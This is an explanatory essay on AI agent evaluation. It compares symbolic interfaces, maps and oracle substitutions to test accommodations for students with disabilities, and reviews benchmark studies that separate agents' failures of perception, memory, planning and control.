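The time limit alone could produce all of these results. In a simple example, two students know all the answers on a 40-question test. Ana answers one question a minute, and Ben, who has a reading disability, needs a minute and a half. The examiner offers 50% extra time, which exactly cancels the difference in speed. If the standard limit is 24 minutes, Ana answers 24 questions and Ben answers 16. With 36 minutes, Ana answers 36 and Ben answers 24. The other rows follow the same calculation, with each score capped at 40.

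| Standard time limit | Ana's gain from extra time | Ben's gain from extra time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 12 | 8 | The student without a disability gains more |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 10 | Both gain equally |
| 36 minutes | 4 | 12 | Differential boost |
| 42 minutes | 0 | 12 | Interaction hypothesis |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | Nobody gains |

In every row, Ben's score with extra time equals Ana's score without it. If speed is not a target skill, the accommodation works as intended on every test, yet only the 42-minute test fits the interaction hypothesis. Ana also scores higher with extra time on the three shorter tests because the standard time limit is needlessly hard on her too.

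The National Research Council raises the main objection to treating a gain for everyone as proof that an accommodation is invalid. For example, if plainer wording on a test also helps native English speakers, that does not make English learners' scores less accurate. It may just mean that the original questions were badly written.

Examiners can still learn from the experiment how much harm they do by giving the accommodation to the wrong person. Suppose a student as fast as Ana gets extra time she doesn't need. She gains twelve marks over an identical classmate on the 24-minute test, but nothing on the 42-minute test. Cuff and colleagues similarly conclude that examiners find it very hard to work out exactly how much time each student needs, but that their mistakes matter much less if everyone else already has enough.

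Ana and Ben also know the same amount, which real students often don't. Extra time can't help someone who doesn't know how to do the question. In a second experiment from 2000, in mathematics, Fuchs and colleagues found that extra time helped pupils without disabilities more on computation, but helped pupils with learning disabilities more on problem solving. They suggested that many of the pupils with learning disabilities didn't know how to do the computations, but could do the reading and writing that the problems required if they had longer. A small gain for the target group may therefore mean that access was never the obstacle, or that it is one but a lack of knowledge is hiding it.

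### When the right people gain for the wrong reason

The National Research Council gives an example in which the scores fit the interaction hypothesis perfectly but the accommodation is absurd. A class takes a spelling test, and a week later takes another of equal difficulty in which anyone may ask for a dictionary. Only the English learners improve. The dictionary clearly hasn't made the test a better measure of spelling. The native speakers may have failed to improve because they were too proud or too lazy to ask for one, or because they had spelled nearly everything correctly the first time.

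That last possibility is a ceiling effect, in which students already near the top of the scale have little room to improve. Runyan's 1991 experiment on extra time, one of the five that Zuriff reviewed, seems to have had this problem. Runyan gave a reading test to 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without, and recorded their scores after the standard 20 minutes and again when they had finished. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly. But anyone who finished within 20 minutes could not gain at all, whatever their score, because their two measurements were the same. Zuriff considered this a flaw in the design. Runyan had not told the students that they would get extra time, and a student who rushed to finish might have done better with more time from the start.

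The difference in gains can be positive even when the target group has barely improved. Abedi and colleagues reported that simplifying the English on a mathematics test narrowed the gap between English learners and native speakers more than any other accommodation they tried. Sireci and colleagues point out that the gap narrowed because native speakers did worse on the simplified version. Reports of a differential boost should therefore give all four averages, not only the difference between the gains.

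Another difficulty is that researchers usually sort students by disability, although the hypothesis is about need. A learning disability may slow one student's reading and leave another's unaffected. In McKevitt's experiment, accommodations lowered the scores of 14% of the students with disabilities. According to *Researchers have important roles in the extended time accommodations process*, most fourth- and eighth-graders who were allowed extra time on one low-stakes mathematics exam used none of it. If many students in the "disabled" group don't need an accommodation, the group's average gain will understate how much it helps those who do.

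Asking teachers which pupils need accommodations does not solve this, because in both of Fuchs's experiments teachers recommended them for far more pupils than benefited. Fuchs and colleagues suggested a more objective approach: give each pupil short tests with and without the accommodation, and check whether the pupil gains more than pupils without disabilities normally do.

### Does the score still mean the same thing?

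Even a well-designed experiment on score gains doesn't settle whether an accommodated test still measures what it is meant to measure, because scores can rise by the right amount even if the test now measures something else. Psychometricians have several ways to check for this, but each can miss it.

Researchers can also examine the test's factor structure, meaning which questions' scores correlate with each other. If a change of format doesn't change what the test measures, this pattern should stay the same. Abedi and colleagues applied the method to whole tests and found that reading and mathematics scores were more closely correlated among English learners than among native speakers. One likely explanation is that the mathematics test was partly testing English learners on their reading. If plainer wording removed that obstacle, the correlation for English learners should fall toward the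 one for native speakers. That would be better evidence that the wording had worked than a rise in the average score.

Analysis of differential item functioning tests, for each question, whether students of equal ability but from different groups are equally likely to answer correctly. Suppose that among students who score 30 out of 40 overall, 70% of those who read the test themselves get question 12 right, but only 50% of those who hear it read aloud do. Question 12 is then harder to answer by ear, perhaps because it asks students to compare two long sentences. Cawthon, Ho and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores*, report that Bolt and Ysseldyke found more such differences when students had a test read aloud, and that the increase was larger in reading and language arts than in mathematics. We would expect this if reading tests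 measure decoding and mathematics tests do not.

However, researchers often estimate ability from the total score on the same test. If reading aloud made every question easier by the same amount, it would raise the totals too, and no single question would stand out. Researchers need information from outside the test to detect a change like that.

College admissions tests provide some evidence, because their scores are supposed to predict how well students will do at college. In the 1980s, researchers compared the college grades of students who had taken the SAT with and without accommodations. For most groups, the accommodated scores were roughly comparable to ordinary ones. The exception was students with learning disabilities who had been allowed extra time, in some cases up to 12 hours for a test that normally took about three. Their college grades were lower than their SAT scores predicted,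 and the shortfall was larger for students who had been given more time. Their high-school grades predicted their college grades accurately, which suggests that the extra time had inflated their SAT scores.

A 2002 study by Cahalan, Mandinach and Camara also found that extended-time SAT scores overpredicted the college grades of students with learning disabilities. The average overprediction, in standardized units, was 0.21 for men and 0.02 for women, although both had received the same kind of accommodation.

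I think this is the strongest evidence that an accommodation can go too far, but college grades depend on access as well as ability. A student whose college provides poor support may get worse grades than an accurate SAT score would predict. Sireci and colleagues add that the researchers could not match the two groups by the courses students took.

Studies of younger pupils often lack an outcome as useful as college grades. Weston compared fourth-graders' mathematics scores, with and without the test read aloud, to their teachers' ratings of them on 33 mathematical operations. The read-aloud scores agreed slightly better with the ratings, but teachers' ratings are not very reliable, so a weak relationship could reflect problems with either the test or the ratings.

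Researchers in US schools are now doing less of this work. *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*, from the National Center on Educational Outcomes, found 13 studies from 2024 that met its criteria. Ten examined what people thought of accommodations, one examined whether individual questions were still comparable, and none examined the structure of a test.

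## Is a symbolic interface an accommodation or a different test?

Giving an agent an accessibility tree instead of a screenshot is like reading the test aloud to Sue. Whether the tree is an accommodation or a modification depends on what the evaluator wants to know, even if the agent, the tasks and the tree are identical. If the question is whether the agent can plan a long task, reading the screen is an access skill and the tree is an accommodation. But reading the screen becomes a target skill, and the tree a modification, if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent could take over someone's computer work, including work in programs that have no usable tree.

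Memory and executive function (holding a plan in mind, resisting distractions, noticing mistakes) are often access skills in schools, which complicates the comparison with AI agents. Lovett's access skills include paying attention until the end of an exam, and Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, count memory, attention and inhibition among the demands that can hide what a child knows. Mitchell describes a classic case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 keynote lecture. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers argued that the babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

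Piaget wanted to know what babies understand, so a baby's failure caused by forgetting shouldn't count against it. Forgetting should count against an agent that duplicates the same slide twice if the test is supposed to measure how well the agent keeps track of its work. A notepad might therefore be an accommodation for a student with a poor memory but a modification for an agent taking this kind of test.

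| The evaluator wants to conclude that the agent can… | Reading the screen and using the controls | Remembering and tracking state | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| work out a plan from complete information | access skill | access skill | target skill |
| carry out a long task without help | access skill | target skill | target skill |
| do a person's work through an ordinary screen | target skill | target skill | target skill |

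### From a larger picture to a list of objectives

The term "symbolic interface" covers changes that give an agent very different amounts of help. The table below lists nine, roughly in order of how much of the task they do for the agent.

| Change | Information it adds | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged image | None | Make out small details |
| Grid overlay | Labelled lines across the image | Estimate positions by eye |
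| Text recognition | The words on the screen, as text | Read words from pixels |
| Numbered controls | Which parts of the screen respond to a click | Find the controls and aim at them |
| Accessibility tree | The name, type and state of each control | Interpret most of the picture |
| Exact coordinates | Where the agent and other objects are | Judge distances, or notice whether it has moved |
| Full map | Places the agent has not visited | Explore and remember the layout |
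| Pathfinding tool | A route to a chosen place | Plan the route |
| List of next objectives | What to do next, and in what order | Break the task into parts and track its progress |

One way to judge an interface change is to ask whether a person with perfect eyesight could have written down the added information by looking at the current screen. If so, the change mostly does the agent's perception for it. Grid lines and recognized text pass this test, but a map of unvisited rooms does not. An accessibility tree may or may not pass. If it lists slides nine and ten while the side panel shows only the first eight, it spares the agent the small amount of exploration needed to find them by scrolling down.

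Exact coordinates would also be a substantial hint on a test of whether agents notice failed actions. A game agent that walks into a wall has to notice that the picture hasn't changed. But if the harness reports its position as (12, 7) before and after the move, the agent can tell that it hasn't moved without comparing the two pictures.

An agent with a pathfinding tool still has to decide where to go, and an agent with a list of objectives still has to work out how to achieve them. An agent with both may have very little left to plan, so it is unclear whose ability the score measures. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its core network and treat prompts and other surrounding software as background conditions, which an evaluator can vary. But they think it makes sense to regard the combination as a new model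 when the software is especially complex. A finished game would then be evidence about the model and harness together, and only weak evidence about the model alone.

Even the mildest change in the table can hurt performance. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 everyday Windows tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 47 when it saw the whole desktop, but only 17 when the view was magnified to 150%, which cut off part of the screen. (A sentence in the paper's breakdown by task type implies only two successes, but the abstract and main table both give 28.3%, or 17.) Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, fell from 12 tasks to none. It kept giving full-screen coordinates while viewing the magnified part, so its clicks landed in the wrong places.

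This magnifier was a poor equivalent of large print because it added a demand on memory. A pupil with a large-print paper has every word in front of her, though on more pages, while the agent had to pan around the desktop and remember what it could no longer see. Sending the whole screen at a higher resolution would have been a closer match.

### Clicking by name and stopping the clock

An agent that clicks controls by name chooses from a list instead of aiming at a point on the screen. Hu and Frank studied a similar difference in language models, between producing an answer and picking one from a fixed set. They regard picking as less demanding, but warn that the options themselves can influence the result. Named controls can do this too. An agent that has never used LibreOffice may not know that a command for duplicating slides exists until it reads "Duplicate Slide" in the list. If the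 harness also lets it choose items from closed menus, it doesn't need to know which menu to open. Aiming is an access skill on most tests of agency, but knowing the procedure may be part of what the test measures.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 without a mouse, to approximate the way many blind people use a computer. It completed 25 of the 60 tasks with the keyboard alone. The agent could still see the full desktop, so TinyFish's company newsletter, *What browser agents see before they think*, is wrong to describe this as a condition in which agents depend entirely on structured data.

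Keyboard control makes state tracking harder because a keystroke goes to whichever window has the focus. Clicking on a window usually moves the focus there, so an agent with a mouse often doesn't need to track it. Without a mouse, Sonnet 4.5 often kept typing into the wrong application after a dialog box appeared. This partly fits the description of both an interface handicap and an agency deficit, since the keyboard caused the extra failures by testing state tracking that the mouse had made unnecessary. Blind and low-vision participants, who had years of practice, completed about 85% of the same tasks without a mouse.

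Pausing a game while the model thinks is the closest equivalent to giving it extra time. In a real-time game, enemies keep moving while the model composes its answer, so some harnesses freeze the game until it finishes. This is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can work out a good strategy, but it is a modification if the goal is to learn whether the agent could control something that can't wait, such as a vehicle. Pausing rarely matters for office software, because a spreadsheet doesn't change while the agent thinks.

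A step limit can act as a time limit even when time doesn't matter. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues allowed 50 steps in the ordinary condition and 100 with the magnifier or the keyboard alone, partly because their blind and low-vision participants needed more actions than sighted ones. Sonnet 4.5 did much worse with either of these, despite having twice as many steps.

### A maze with and without a map

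The maze below has three corridors of four squares each. An agent starts at S and has 20 moves to reach G. It doesn't know which corridor G is in.

```
###########
#G...S....#
#####.#####
#####.#####
#####.#####
#####.#####
###########
```

Trying a wrong corridor takes eight moves, four in and four back. An agent that remembers where it has been can try both wrong corridors and still reach the goal on move 20. An agent that forgets, and chooses a corridor at random each time it returns to S, also has time for three tries, but it may repeat a corridor it has already searched. The chance that all three tries are wrong is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%, so it reaches the goal about 70% of the time.

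Suppose Agent C has a perfect memory but can't tell walls from openings in a picture, and never finishes a maze when it has to rely on a picture. Agent D reads pictures perfectly but forgets which corridors it has tried. An evaluator could show each agent either the neighbouring squares or the whole maze, as a picture or as text.

| What the agent receives | Agent C finishes | Agent D finishes |
|---|---|---|
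| Picture of the neighbouring squares | 0% | 70% |
| Text describing the neighbouring squares | 100% | 70% |
| Picture of the whole maze | 0% | 100% |
| Text map of the whole maze | 100% | 100% |

Both agents improve between the top and bottom rows, but Agent D had no trouble seeing. It gained 30 points because the map showed it where the goal was, so it no longer had to explore or remember anything. Evaluators might easily compare only these two rows, because a harness that supplies text often supplies a map as well, and they could then mistake Agent D's gain for the result of removing a perception problem. Text about the neighbouring squares gives a cleaner comparison because it helps only Agent C, as a valid accommodation should under the interaction hypothesis.

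Whether the full map is a modification depends again on the claim. It would be a fair way to test whether an agent can plan a route from complete information, though this maze would be a poor choice because the route is a straight line. With a fixed map, the agent also has to keep track of where it is, which it doesn't have to do if the harness redraws the map after every move with the agent's position marked.

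### Text can be the harder format

Accessibility trees can have large gaps. TinyFish notes that charts, custom editors and games may have no entries in the tree, and that a button with only an icon may appear without a name. Some trees also fail to record that a menu has opened, so an agent can't tell whether its last action worked. If the agent then clicks again and closes the menu, someone reading the log could easily mistake this for a failure to check its own work.

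Gaps like these are probably common on the web. *A11y-Bench* (Tschoner, 2025) reports that over 94% of homepages violate accessibility standards. But this figure includes faults such as low-contrast text, which make a page harder to see without affecting its accessibility tree, so the share of pages with a misleading tree must be lower.

A complete tree can still be hard to use because it is long and repetitive and represents screen layout badly. A picture makes it obvious which box is to the right of the total, but an agent reading the tree may have to work that out from a list of positions. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) describes A11y-Compressor, a method that reorganizes the tree and cuts it to 22% of its original length. Agents using the shorter version scored an average of 5.1 percentage points higher on OSWorld. Some of that gain presumably came from the tree being easier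 to read, but the new version also points out pop-up windows, which could have helped separately.

Text can also give an agent information that the picture doesn't contain. Mitchell's example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which people look at a few pairs of coloured grids and infer the rule that turns one into the other. AI models usually received the colours as digits meant as arbitrary labels, with red as 2 and light blue as 8. But when Mitchell's group asked models to explain their answers on a simpler version, ConceptARC, one of Google's Gemini models gave a rule about the sizes of the numbers, which a person looking at colours could not have found.

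The same models did badly when given the grids as images. In some cases they stated the intended rule correctly but got the grid's dimensions wrong, which is good evidence that poor vision was hiding an ability to reason. So the digits removed a real obstacle but also introduced a shortcut. Evaluators could reduce the shortcut's effect by assigning the digits at random for each puzzle, or by using words instead.

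### Competence and performance

The argument for adapting a test to an agent relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but probably knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists already do in babies and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them puppet shows, which require no movement, the babies stare longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone calls a comparison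 "species-fair" if it allows for each creature's limitations in this way. To make a comparison species-fair, researchers can put human limits on a machine, put a machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

A fair comparison sometimes requires removing a program's advantages. Firestone points out that programs that beat people at video games have often had a constant view of the complete map and faster reactions than any human. These advantages might partly explain the programs' strange strategies.

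In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. They describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can lower a model's score even if it has the competence. The task may make irrelevant demands, the model may not have enough computation to work through the problem, or one process inside the network may interfere with another. Pausing the clock would help with the second, because some models fail a problem when they must answer briefly but solve it when they can write out a longer chain of reasoning.

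Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. An experiment can establish the first condition but not the second, which is equivalent to the distinction between access and target skills.

Hu and Frank tested whether irrelevant demands hurt weaker models more. They compared easier and harder ways of answering the same questions in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one task, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it assigned to them. In another, the model completed a pattern of digits, either by writing the answer or by choosing among options.

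The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. This interaction was statistically significant in three of the four areas Hu and Frank tested. The exception was a set of trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if it and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. The overall pattern is a form of differential boost, with small models in place of students with disabilities. They mostly measured the difference in log odds, a scale on which a rise from 50% to 68% counts about the same as a rise from 90% to 95%. This makes ceiling effects less of a problem than with ordinary percentages.

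They also argue that a test with fewer demands is "purer" but not necessarily easier. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes which other skills it requires. The distinction is right in principle, but they admit that their account of a demand is informal. Letting a model choose from a short list could make a test of its knowledge both purer and easier, because the list excludes most of the mistakes the model might have made.

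Some researchers reject adaptation altogether. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an ongoing dispute between those who want people and models to take identical tests and those who want tests designed for how each works. Identical tests at least prevent evaluators from unknowingly helping their favourite model.

### Can any failure be excused?

The linguist Roni Katzir objects to applying Chomsky's distinction to language models at all. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote his view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". His objection has some force for agents that work from screenshots. Sue's eyesight is separate from her ability to read, but many models interpret images and make plans with the same network, so when one of them misreads a menu, the fault is in the network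 that also does its planning.

However, a model that reads screens badly may still plan well. The models that found the right rule for a ConceptARC puzzle and then miscounted its squares had still found the rule, even if Katzir could reasonably call the miscounting a failure of competence. An evaluator can separate an interface handicap from an agency deficit as long as the abilities involved are distinguishable, even if they don't belong to different parts of the system.

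The more serious worry is that a defender can always find another excuse, such as that the agent would have succeeded with a better tree, more time, or a map. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that, at minimum, the excuse must explain the failure better than the absence of the ability does. But people can disagree for a long time about which explanation is better. Millière and Rathkopf describe one such case. Webb and colleagues reported that language models were good at letter puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did much worse when the alphabet was rearranged, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required the models to count letters, which they couldn't do reliably without a tool.

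Both explanations fit the low scores, but giving the model a reliable counting tool would help distinguish them. If counting was the obstacle, the model should then do about as well on the rearranged alphabet as on the normal one. If it still does badly on the rearranged alphabet, difficulty with counting doesn't explain the low scores. The tool must only count, because one that also worked out which letters corresponded would do the reasoning being tested, as a pathfinding tool would in a test of route planning.

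Harding and Sharadin try to make this sort of reasoning more rigorous. In their account, a model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is "trying" to. The evaluator can therefore search for the conditions that suit each model best, which they consider fairer than using one prompt for all. But someone could choose conditions that give the answer away. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" will correctly answer 23 + 34, but this doesn't show that it can add.

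They would therefore decide in advance how to test whether an answer is a real attempt. The answer should change when the evaluator changes something that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as writing "plus" instead of "+". An evaluator could apply the same test to the maze, where the agent's route should change if the goal moves to another corridor but not if the map marks walls with X instead of #. An agent that fails the first check may have memorized a route, and one that fails the second may have trouble with the format.

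Anyone who blames a low score on the interface should predict how much a different interface would raise it. If misreadings and misclicks explain Agent A's 22%, it should reach about 74% with perfect perception and control. If it stays near 22%, something else caused the low score. It helps to record the planned interface change and the expected gain before the test, because almost any rise will look like confirmation afterwards.

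Firestone gives two examples in which the excuse failed. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. The second example is image-recognition networks of the late 2010s, which had trouble judging whether two shapes were the same. People could learn one such problem from six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The pictures were simple and the only possible answers were "same" and "different", so it was hard to blame the format. Firestone concedes that some other test might still have revealed the ability, but fewer plausible excuses remained.

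Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 with the full screen, with a magnifier and with only the keyboard. In all three conditions, it sometimes completed every step of a task except the last, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply". This looks more like an agency deficit than the misdirected keystrokes do. But the agent worked from images in every condition, so it might have misread the screen as showing a finished task.

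## How can an experiment tell failures of perception, memory, planning and control apart?

To investigate why Sonnet 4.5 omits the last steps of a task, an evaluator could give it a correct written description of the screen, including which files have unsaved changes. If it then pressed "Save", it had probably misread the screenshot earlier. If it still declared the task finished, misreading would be an unlikely cause. The description should cover the whole screen, because a single sentence about the unsaved file would also remind the agent to save it.

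In an oracle substitution experiment, the evaluator replaces the output of one component of an agent, such as its perception, with the correct answer from the environment and sees how the score changes. Evaluators can also build tasks that don't need a particular component, test one skill by itself, or read failed runs and label what went wrong.

### Replacing one component with the right answer

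*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, with and without a separate planning program. In one role, the model looked at a picture of the scene and chose the actions itself. In the other, it only answered yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a conventional planning program used the answers to work out the actions. Such a program makes no planning mistakes as long as its facts are right. The model answered more questions before and after each action, and if an answer contradicted the one expected under the plan, the program read the scene again and made a new plan.

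The tasks came from two simulated settings. In Blocksworld, the agent rearranges coloured blocks into columns, and it can see all of them. In the household setting, a robot does chores such as setting a table, and much of the house is out of view. These are the average success rates of five open models:

| | The model plans | A program plans from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9% | 46% |
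| Household | 34% | 5% |

In the Blocksworld experiment, the same models received the same kind of pictures, but success rose by 37 points when they no longer had to plan, so bad planning was a large part of the problem. The program still failed more than half the tasks, presumably because some of the answers it got were wrong.

By the same reasoning, perfect planning would have made the household agent 29 points worse, which can't be right. The substitution changed how much the agent needed from its perception. A model that plans for itself can ignore most of the room, but the planning program can need up to 120 yes-or-no answers in one episode, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. If every error were fatal, a model that was right 99% of the time would get through 120 questions only 30% of the time. Even the strongest models were below 90% on some household questions, such as whether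 an object was open or within reach.

Merler and colleagues also tried the opposite of an oracle by giving one model blank images. Its success rate fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household tasks. The model was apparently guessing sensible chores from the written instructions, which also described the objects that were out of view, so its household score is weak evidence of how well it sees. Testing with blank images takes little effort, and evaluators should probably do it before they credit or blame an agent's perception.

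None of ViPlan's eight methods has the model plan from a complete and correct description of the scene, which would be a useful condition. Merler and colleagues did give the full state to the planning program to confirm that every household task could be solved, but that removes both the model's perception and its planning as sources of error. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (Li and Yu, 2026) comes closer, using exact three-dimensional scene descriptions as an oracle to separate a model's reasoning from its perception on spatial questions.

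An experiment can also replace the model's exploration. *Theory of Space* (2026) tests whether models can learn the layout of a place by moving around it. The model either explores for itself or reads the log of a scripted program that explored for it. According to its project page, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 with the program's log and 0.46 when it explored for itself, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.60 and 0.57. Poor exploration therefore seems to lower GPT-5.2's score much more than Gemini 3 Pro's, although the two models score similarly with the log.

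Evaluators can use imperfect oracles to improve perception by degrees and see where the score stops rising. *Exploring Bottlenecks in VLM-LLM Navigation* (2026) reports that beyond a certain accuracy, better perception brought diminishing returns in how often an agent reached its destination. Testing intermediate levels helps in deciding what to fix, because a test of perfect perception alone can't show whether a modest improvement would have been nearly as good.

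The main practical difficulty is that the oracle's answer has to be given to the model, usually as more text. *When More Is Less* (2026) added spatial and common-sense information to visual questions for three families of models and found that this did not necessarily improve their reasoning. If an agent's score doesn't change when it receives a perfect description of the screen, its perception may already have been fine, or the agent may have missed the useful line in a long description. One way to check is to ask the agent a few simple questions about the description. If it can't say which slide is selected when the text states this plainly, the oracle hasn't fixed its perception.

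### Tasks that leave something out

Evaluators can also design a task that doesn't need a component, instead of repairing it. To test whether agents change their plans when they see something unexpected, Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) removed walking and grasping from a household simulator in *AsgardBench*. The agent issues commands such as "FIND Mug" and "PICKUP Mug", and the simulator places the agent in front of the mug, facing the right way. When the agent puts something down, the simulator chooses a drawer or a stretch of worktop with enough room.

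The agent still has to notice the state of the objects around it. One of the 108 tasks is to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. If the mug is dirty at the start, the agent should wash it before making coffee, and if the sink is full, the agent has to empty it before washing the mug. At every turn the agent writes a complete plan, but the simulator carries out only the first action. The agent then receives new pictures and is told whether the action succeeded, but not why.

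When Tupini and colleagues added explanations to the error messages, such as that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it, every model improved. Three of them did at least as well with explanations and no pictures as with pictures and no explanations. Helpful error messages can evidently replace some of the agent's perception and planning. Two benchmarks with the same tasks and screenshots could therefore measure different skills if one has more informative error messages.

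Even with navigation and grasping removed, the test still depended on perception as well as planning. Tupini and colleagues examined the failures and found that some came from misread pictures. GPT-4o, for example, mistook a reflection for flames and concluded that a pan was on fire. Models also had trouble telling whether they were holding an object, because the simulator shows a held object floating at the bottom of the picture, where it can seem to be resting on a table. The researchers also found this hard to judge in some pictures, so they drew a translucent hand over anything the agent was holding. Every model did worse without the hand. The hand is a good example of an accommodation, because nobody wants to measure whether an agent can interpret a quirk of the simulator.

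Other changes affected memory. By default, the agent sees the pictures from before and after its last action, and it can write itself a list of things to remember. Models did worse without the earlier picture. Removing the list had mixed effects, and Tupini and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them. A list won't much help an agent that never wrote down that the plate was dirty.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 4,209 cases in which they write a plan but never carry it out. In some cases, the agent must write a complete plan, including which software tools to use and in what order. In others, it sees a half-finished task and must give the next one to three actions. A language model then judges whether the plan would work, grades how serious its faults are, and assigns up to six kinds of error, such as misunderstanding the goal, breaking a constraint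 or inventing facts.

GPT-4o produced a correct complete plan in 19.5% of cases but chose the next actions correctly in 57.6%. For GPT-5, the figures were 74.5% and 77.4%. A complete plan has more steps to get wrong, so some gap would appear even if a model were equally good at every step. GPT-4o's gap therefore doesn't by itself show that it can't think far ahead, though the comparison with GPT-5's much smaller gap is still informative.

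This method works particularly well for studying recovery, which is hard to do when an agent is also struggling with a screen. In 300 cases, Sun and colleagues made an important tool return an error and supplied a substitute. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute 78% of the time and GPT-4o 42% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in 24% of cases. In another set, the researchers removed a tool that the task required, so the right response was to say that the task was impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 16% of the time. None of these agents had to click on anything, so misplaced clicks can't explain their failures.

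A good plan may not lead to success. Sun and colleagues tested this by having models carry out their plans on two other benchmarks, before and after revising them in response to criticism. On τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, the share of GPT-4o's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 35% to 65.5%, but its average reward for executing them rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Perhaps GPT-4o executed good plans badly, a failure that Sun and colleagues' own benchmark is meant to help detect. But the criticism used the same list of errors as the grading, so the revised plans may also have improved more on the judge's criteria than in substance.

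Simplifying a task can remove part of the ability it is meant to measure. An agent that receives the mug whenever it types "FIND Mug" never has to search the cupboards or remember which ones it has opened. That is fine for testing how agents revise their plans, but a high score wouldn't show that the agent could find a mug in a real kitchen. Tupini and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications make the benchmark less realistic.

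### Testing one skill at a time

Another approach is to stop the task, show the agent one frame, and ask a question about it, such as which slide is selected or whether a menu is open. If the agent can't answer, it has a perception problem, though it may have other problems too. Guan and colleagues' tests of single sliders and date pickers, described earlier, isolate control in much the same way.

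Questions about single pictures can help distinguish failures of perception from other failures. *Reasoning Path and Latent State Analysis for Multi-view Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on scenes photographed from several positions. The models did well on what was visible in a single picture but much worse when they had to combine pictures. An evaluator who asked only about single pictures would have concluded that these models understood the scenes.

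A question about the picture is most useful when it matches a step in the task. *Do You See Me* (2025) pairs visual puzzles with questions about the facts needed to solve them. In one pair, the model has to count the black dots in certain boxes. It counts seven instead of four, and makes the same mistake when it solves the puzzle. The rest of its reasoning is sound, so the miscount convincingly explains the wrong answer.

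The reverse inference is less safe, because a model may see something correctly and then fail to use it. *Sophon* (2026) asked open models of about seven billion parameters to describe a picture and then answer a question about it. In roughly 25–30% of cases, the description was right but the answer contradicted it. *Sophon* also found that information about left and right was still present inside the network when the model answered. *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) similarly found that a wider set of models often had the visual information but struggled to apply it when working directly from images. An agent could therefore answer every question about its screenshots correctly and still act as if it had misread them. It is unclear whether to call this a failure of perception or of reasoning, and testing either skill separately could miss it.

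Evaluators can test an agent's memory in a similar way by asking it to draw a map. In *Theory of Space*, the agent records its current beliefs about the layout on a grid after each step, and the evaluators compare the grid with the real layout. If the agent puts an object in the wrong square as soon as it sees it, it misperceived the object. If it first puts the object in the right square and later changes this to a wrong one, it saw the object correctly and then lost track of it. Agents made both kinds of error. They also kept old beliefs after the evaluators had moved objects, and this problem was notably worse with images than with text.

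*Denser Input, Worse Agent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used this distinction to investigate why vision-language models explore a space less well than text-only models, although a picture contains more information than the matching description. It found two causes. The models that used images often misjudged which way objects were facing, which the text-only models did not have to infer from images. Beliefs also drifted from turn to turn at similar rates in both kinds of model, so better perception would not fix the drift.

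The researchers then tried to repair both faults with separate perception agents and an external map. The maps improved for all three models, but task scores rose for one, stayed the same for another and fell for the third. The researchers attribute this to how much of the world each model had mapped, which depended on how it explored. An accurate map of half a building doesn't help an agent find something in the other half. They also describe a capability threshold above which a model benefits from a better map, but three models are too few to establish where such a threshold lies or whether it exists.

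*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question targets one of 20 skills. Across the 18 models tested, errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

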